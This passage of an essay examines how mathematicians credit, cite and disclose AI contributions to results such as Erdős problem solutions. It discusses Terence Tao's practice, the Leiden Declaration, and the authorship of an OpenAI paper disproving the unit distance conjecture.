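Tao now describes the result in his abstract as a special case of known constructions, cites the earlier papers and thanks Ihringer. Someone who knew the field had to recognise the parabolas, because disclosure alone would not have led Tao to those papers. Experts have similarly recognised earlier work in some AI solutions to Erdős problems.

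As in the hypothetical case of the 1962 lemma, Tao should give the same citations whether the model reproduced Baker and Ebert's family from its training data or rediscovered it. Nobody knows which happened, so the episode is uncertain evidence of what AlphaEvolve can do.

### The people behind the model

Klowden and Tao raise a broader version of this problem. They ask whether the usual system of citation can give proper credit when a result has hundreds or thousands of "hidden" contributors, or whether it is enough to cite the model. They mean the people whose work the model was trained on and the engineers who chose that material. They don't answer the question, but write that standards for credit and citation are "desperately needed".

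Authors can name some of the engineers behind AlphaEvolve, but nobody can list the mathematicians whose papers shaped its output. Georgiev and colleagues thank more than a dozen people, including Alexander Novikov, lead author on the report that introduced AlphaEvolve, and the team that built its user interface.

A human author has debts of this kind too. No one cites the calculus textbook she learned from, and Tao points out in his congress essay that models depend on theories mathematicians have built and rebuilt over centuries. Citing the model might be enough for that general debt, but it is not enough when a specific idea has a specific source. Citing AlphaEvolve for the parabolas is like citing a library for a theorem, because readers learn where the author looked but not whose work she found there. The comparison with a textbook also leaves out consent. The Leiden Declaration complains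 that companies have built many models on papers obtained through licences that were never meant for AI, or by violating copyright.

In a separate clause on attributing specific ideas, the declaration's working group asks authors to make a "proactive effort" to find and credit the sources that made a new result possible. It also asks them to state in the paper when they can't give a satisfactory attribution.

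By this standard Tao did well on the two-dimensional theorem, though partly thanks to Ihringer. The clause requires effort, but an author can search and still miss a 1992 paper written in a different vocabulary. He can, however, commit to correcting the record once someone tells him.

The instruction to admit a failed attribution is harder to apply. Authors can almost never trace everything a language model drew on, so if they followed the instruction literally, nearly every paper that relied on one would include the same sentence about unknown sources, and readers would soon skip it. Authors would help readers more by saying where they searched, which earlier results they gave the model and which known construction its output most resembles. Georgiev and colleagues do much of this for the Kakeya and Nikodym problems.

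Tao sets a stricter test. He expects authors to be able to give an expert-level talk that is "properly attributed" as well as correct. Before Ihringer's message, he could have given a correct talk on the two-dimensional theorem, but he would have unknowingly misattributed it. Authors can test their own understanding before they publish, but to attribute ideas correctly they also depend on what other people happen to know.

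### How Tao reports his own use of AI

The Nikodym paper is the best example of what Tao asks for. In it, he names the tools, says which steps they contributed to and which they did not, and explains why he replaced the machine arguments with his own. The statements about AI use in his other papers are much shorter and vary in quality.

Tao and Teräväinen (2025), in *Quantitative correlations and some problems on prime factors of consecutive integers*, prove several conjectures of Erdős and others about how many prime factors neighbouring numbers have. In the acknowledgements they state that they used ChatGPT to generate "initial code for the graphs displayed in this paper", but that the text is "entirely human-generated", which rules out the use readers are most likely to suspect. They don't give the version of ChatGPT or say how they checked the code. This level of detail seems proportionate,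 because a mistake in a graph would not affect the theorems, although it could mislead readers about the numerical evidence.

They are more precise about someone else's use of AI. In a remark, Tao and Teräväinen credit Przemek Chojecki, "using GPT 5.4 Thinking", with the observation that their first theorem also settles another question of Erdős and Ronald Graham. They link to the discussion in which he made it and take responsibility for the argument by writing out the proof in their paper. Other mathematicians could easily copy this way of giving credit and disclosing the use of AI together.

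The philosophical article by Klowden and Tao is less clear about their use of AI. They say that three digital agents inserted themselves into the text while they were writing it with standard software, and a footnote adds that all of these "contributions" were "promptly removed". This is as much a joke as a disclosure, and it covers only the help they didn't want. Both say they use several AI tools in their daily research, but they thank only a colleague in the acknowledgements. A reader can't tell whether they used AI deliberately for this article, for instance to look for references. They could have settled this with one more sentence, even if it only said that they had used none.

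Tao wrote a one-sentence disclosure for his congress essay, listing four uses of AI: searching the literature, generating diagrams, autocompleting text and converting his lecture slides into a paper. He refers readers to it where he warns against covert use. But he doesn't name the tools, although COPE asks for this and he has done it elsewhere. He also doesn't mention risks or how he dealt with them, although his own list calls for both.

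The last item on the list, converting the slides, is the most important and the least clear. Slides usually contain short phrases and pictures, so someone or something had to write the sentences that connect them. Tao may have written the prose after a program changed the file format, or he may have revised whole paragraphs drafted by a language model. The essay presents his opinions under his name, and many of the academics whose disapproval he describes would want to know how much of the wording is his, even though no theorem depends on the answer.

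## Credit and authorship when AI solves an Erdős problem

When Tao writes a paper alone, he knows which steps were his and which came from software. This is harder to establish for solutions that strangers post on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started the site in 2023 as a list for his own use and added a comment section in August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. By that winter, hobbyists and students were using the site to post proofs written by language models.

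The site's labels are a poor guide to credit. "Open" means roughly that somebody looked for a published solution and didn't find one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten "open" problems that earlier papers had already solved. Bloom marks a problem as solved whether a model has found an old proof or produced a new one, but only a new proof could give anyone priority.

### Tao's wiki page

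Tao started a public wiki page on AI contributions to Erdős problems. It separates new solutions from old ones that a tool found in the literature, and from formalizations, in which a tool translates a known proof into Lean. In January 2026, Tao put an AI solution in the page's first section if nobody knew of an earlier proof and moved it to the second if one turned up, so an entry's placement is provisional. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper that Bloom coauthored, notes that experts can need considerable time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work.

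Most of the early entries were literature searches. Scientific American, quoted by Human Progress, used the page to report that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly by finding existing papers. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof with little human input.

Tao attached caveats about drawing general conclusions from the page about AI's mathematical ability. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts on the problems that includes failures as well as successes. In early 2026 it showed a success rate of one or two per cent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

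Solutions have come faster since then. In August 2026, the research group Epoch AI (2026) chose 68 open Erdős problems for a benchmark. Of these, 17 now have solutions, a count that includes any solved without AI. Bloom's site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones that month. By then, Tao had stepped away from the site's community to do other work.

### Three early cases

Credit is easiest to divide for Problem #367. Wouter van Doorn disproved part of it in November 2025, but his argument relied on an identity he had not proved. Tao gave the identity to Gemini, which proved it, and Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, Harmonic's AI prover, to formalize the argument in Lean. Van Doorn had the idea and gets the credit for the disproof. Gemini proved a step he had already stated, and the formalization made the result more certain without adding an idea.

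A model supplied the main argument for #728. The problem is to determine how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be for whole numbers where *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, used GPT-5.2 Pro to show that the gap can be of the order of log *n* infinitely often. Barreto then used Aristotle to produce a Lean proof. Tao said that, after some feedback on a first attempt, AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously".

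The word "autonomously" leaves out some skill in prompting. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so he and Price learned to write prompts that made the problem seem easier than it was.

Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, is the only named author of the write-up, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), although he had ChatGPT write the text. The paper credits the solution to a combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle "operated by Kevin Barreto", which is accurate about Barreto's role but omits Price. The acknowledgements add that Alexeev ran Aristotle to simplify the proof, a user called KoishiChan searched the literature, and Tao suggested further ideas and found more references. Sothanaphan presents the paper as a write-up of Aristotle's proof, so he isn't claiming the theorem, but anyone who saw only his name in a bibliography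 could easily think that he was.

Other mathematicians then noticed that the method closely resembled one in a 2014 paper by Carl Pomerance. Pomerance wrote a short note showing that his earlier methods also solve #728. He had not published a solution before, so he doesn't have priority for the theorem, but later authors should cite him for the method.

Erdős and Ronald Graham posed Problem #281 in 1980. In January 2026, Neel Somani obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro, and Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. KoishiChan then found that the answer follows from a 1936 result of Harold Davenport and Erdős combined with a theorem of Rogers so obscure that Erdős had apparently not known of it. Tao moved #281 to the second section of the wiki, but noted that the new proof was quite different from the one based on these older results.

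Somani and the model still have a new proof, but under the convention of priority it earns much less credit than the first one. Barreto and Price had learned this on Christmas Day 2025, when they announced a solution to #333 and another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had settled it in 1977.

### Human authorship and the expert talk

Tao agrees with the Leiden Declaration on authorship. Its working group writes that "credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community". Tao quotes this clause with approval in his congress essay and adds his own rule of thumb: authors should not publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they are able to give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert-level talk on it. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as "incomplete", even if a proof assistant has verified it.

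He reaches this rule by asking what mathematicians want from solving problems. If they wanted only as many solutions as possible, they would get many wrong ones, so they also want verification. Nobody may understand a verified proof, so they want a clear explanation too. Other mathematicians then have to digest the result and use it in their own work, and eventually someone has to put the best version into textbooks. A proof that has passed Lean but no one can explain has completed two of these five stages.

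The Erdős site already has dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of which no expert has offered to vouch for. Some submitters say they are not qualified to vouch for their own submissions. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that he sees more and more papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked and that no human has read or will read.

Authors already have to write a paper, but a talk is useful because a model can produce fluent text for an author who has understood none of it. That author would find it much harder to answer questions from a room of specialists. Tao also observes that AI can make a written proof too smooth. Human authors tend to leave traces of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers and in doing so came to understand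 how Bourgain thought.

Few journals ask authors for a talk, so the rule depends mostly on the authors' honesty. Tao lists one possible venue, *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed video journal of research talks.

Tao's wish for less emphasis on being first follows from the same five stages. The first mathematician to solve a problem gets most of the reward, although solving it completes only the first stage. This did little harm when solving a hard problem usually meant developing a technique that others could learn and teach. Tao cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people target it, and argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to target measures of this kind.

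### Eight authors and one prompt

Tao faced these questions as an author when he joined a paper on #1196, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies "primitive" sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős measured such a set by adding up 1/(*a* log *a*) over its members *a*. In the 1960s, he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least *x*, the sum can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, one of the paper's eight authors, had proved the best earlier bound, about 1.399.

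The new method uses a random walk through the divisors of a number. At each step, the walk divides the current number *n* by a prime power that divides it, choosing each power of a prime *p* with probability log *p* / log *n*. From 12, for example, it goes to 6 or to 3 with probability about 28 per cent each, and to 4 with probability about 44 per cent. Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can meet a primitive set at most once. In one version of the argument, the starting points are chosen so that the walk passes through each *n* above *x* with probability close to 1/(*n* log *n*). Erdős's sum is then close to the probability of meeting the set, which can't be more than 1.

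GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price obtained it with a single prompt. Earlier in the year, Tao had observed that the solutions to Erdős problems that AI found most independently tended to be the easiest and least novel. This proof does not fit that pattern well, because mathematicians seem to have overlooked its method since a 1935 paper by Erdős, and the method leads to several other theorems.

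Alexeev and colleagues set out the contributions theorem by theorem. An autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro gave the initial proof for #1196, and a similar run did the same for #1217, a related problem about chains of divisors. The model assisted with a new proof of Erdős's primitive set conjecture, for which people contributed the downward walk and suggested two key lemmas. The authors list five remarks that came from GPT's comments and say they discarded other suggestions. They link to the conversation that produced the first proof and state that the human authors generated and reviewed all the final proofs.

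This disclosure is better than most in Tao's other papers, but it is more informative about the models than about the people. It doesn't identify who wrote the prompt, and because the authors are listed alphabetically, readers can't tell that Price obtained the first proof or that Lichtman had spent years on the subject. The affiliations do show that Alexeev works at OpenAI, which matters because the authors credit OpenAI's models with so much.

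The paper also shows that the expert-talk rule is ambiguous. By his own account, Price doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from language models. If the rule applies to the authors as a group, the paper meets it, because Lichtman or Tao could give the talk. If it applies to each author, Price might have to be removed, even though the paper would not exist without him. The group reading seems fairer, and mathematicians have long written joint papers in which no author could explain every part. But it is harder to reconcile with Tao's request that all authors take responsibility for what AI contributed, because Price has to answer for a proof while relying on his coauthors to tell him it is correct.

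### A paper by OpenAI

The paper on the best-known AI solution of an Erdős problem names OpenAI as its only author. The solution concerns the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Erdős used a square grid to get slightly more than *n* pairs, and conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could reach *n*^(1+δ) for a fixed δ above zero once *n* is large. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture.

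Four days later, Computational Complexity's *Two Erdos Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026) named three of the people involved: Lijie Chen, who used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that the blog should not single out the people at the end of the process. A second post on the blog accepted his argument and compared the paper to the one on the Higgs boson, which lists "ATLAS Collaboration" as its author. But it proposed that once a company releases a model to the public, the model becomes a tool, and outsiders who prove theorems with it need not add the company as an author.

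Collective authorship has advantages. Unlike a model, a company can own copyright and declare a conflict of interest, and no short list of names would fairly credit everyone who built the system. But the ATLAS physicists list nearly three thousand names at the end of their paper, and the blog post recommends that OpenAI list everyone who worked on the model if it publishes. Bubeck gave a good reason not to name only three people, but it doesn't justify naming nobody. Without a name, readers don't know who will answer for a mistake.

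Mathematicians have not agreed on whom to credit, though their citations are beginning to treat OpenAI as an ordinary author. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, write that the theorem is "due to an internal model at OpenAI". Will Sawin, one of that paper's nine authors, lists the company as the author in the bibliography of *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), which improves the result. Li and Su (2026), in *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points*, likewise credit the one modern theorem their proof requires to an "OpenAI preprint" on colouring the plane.

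OpenAI's proof would be hard to reconcile with the attribution half of Tao's rule. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, writes that the literature contains closely related ideas that the paper doesn't properly reference. If a human had left them out, she says, readers would assume the author had found the ideas independently, but a model is in some sense "familiar" with all the earlier work. Computational Complexity had praised the paper's "healthy references section", but a long bibliography doesn't necessarily show where each idea came from.

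Alon and colleagues did much of the missing work. They trace parts of the argument to Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, to Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, and to Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. They also give a shorter proof that they could explain in a talk. Together the two papers meet Tao's standard, but the explanation and much of the attribution came from outsiders whom OpenAI asked to look at the proof. In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Victor Wang asks whether Hajir and his coauthors ever imagined that a company might use their work for headlines with large financial implications.

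### Should the model get the credit?

The obvious objection to the Leiden clause is that it misdescribes what happened. Erdős's grid comes from the simplest of many number systems. Sawin explains that experts had no reason to expect more from the others, because for any fixed system the natural calculation gives Erdős's own bound. The model instead used a sequence of increasingly complicated systems. Jacob Tsimerman had thought of something similar while trying to build a counterexample, but found it too daunting to pursue. Arul Shankar concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Van Doorn says that many of his own recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI".

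The writer Gary Marcus argues that the proof was AI-assisted, not AI-generated. Alon and colleagues state in a footnote that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, another OpenAI tool. Their account supports calling the proof AI-generated, though people chose the problem and revised the text.

Tao's practice suggests an answer to the objection. In the #1196 paper, he and his coauthors state that a model generated the first proof, but they list only people as authors. Read literally, the Leiden clause that credit should not go to automated systems might forbid even that statement. The clause makes more sense if "credit" means the rewards that mathematicians compete for, such as jobs and prizes, which a model has no use for. Readers still need to know where a proof came from.

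That still leaves the question of which human, if any, should be rewarded for a proof that a model found from one prompt. Under the old convention, the person who typed the prompt first would have a claim. If mathematicians cared less about who was first, as Tao does, more of the reward would go to people who, like van Doorn, understand, simplify and generalise a model's idea. Van Doorn says his final proofs are simpler and easier to read than what ChatGPT gave him.

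A stricter policy would be to publish no AI-generated proofs. It would spare referees the papers that Bloom describes, and it has some support in the values of the Leiden Declaration. The declaration's working group asks mathematicians to consider whether to use automated tools at all, and suggests that preserving the field's values may be worth a delay in results. But a ban would have blocked publication of the first proof of #1196, which people have since used to develop short, readable proofs of other theorems. Journals would also struggle to enforce it, and authors would have a strong reason to hide their use of AI, the outcome Tao most wants to avoid.

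Tao instead makes understanding the requirement. He accepts that journals might use AI to filter out submissions with poor verification or missing attribution, but he doesn't think they can do without human referees. Requiring understanding would still keep many correct proofs out of journals, at least for a time. Tao lists Palomar, a registry of formalized proofs, as part of the field's new infrastructure. A verified proof that nobody can yet explain could stay in a registry like that until someone is able to give a talk on it.
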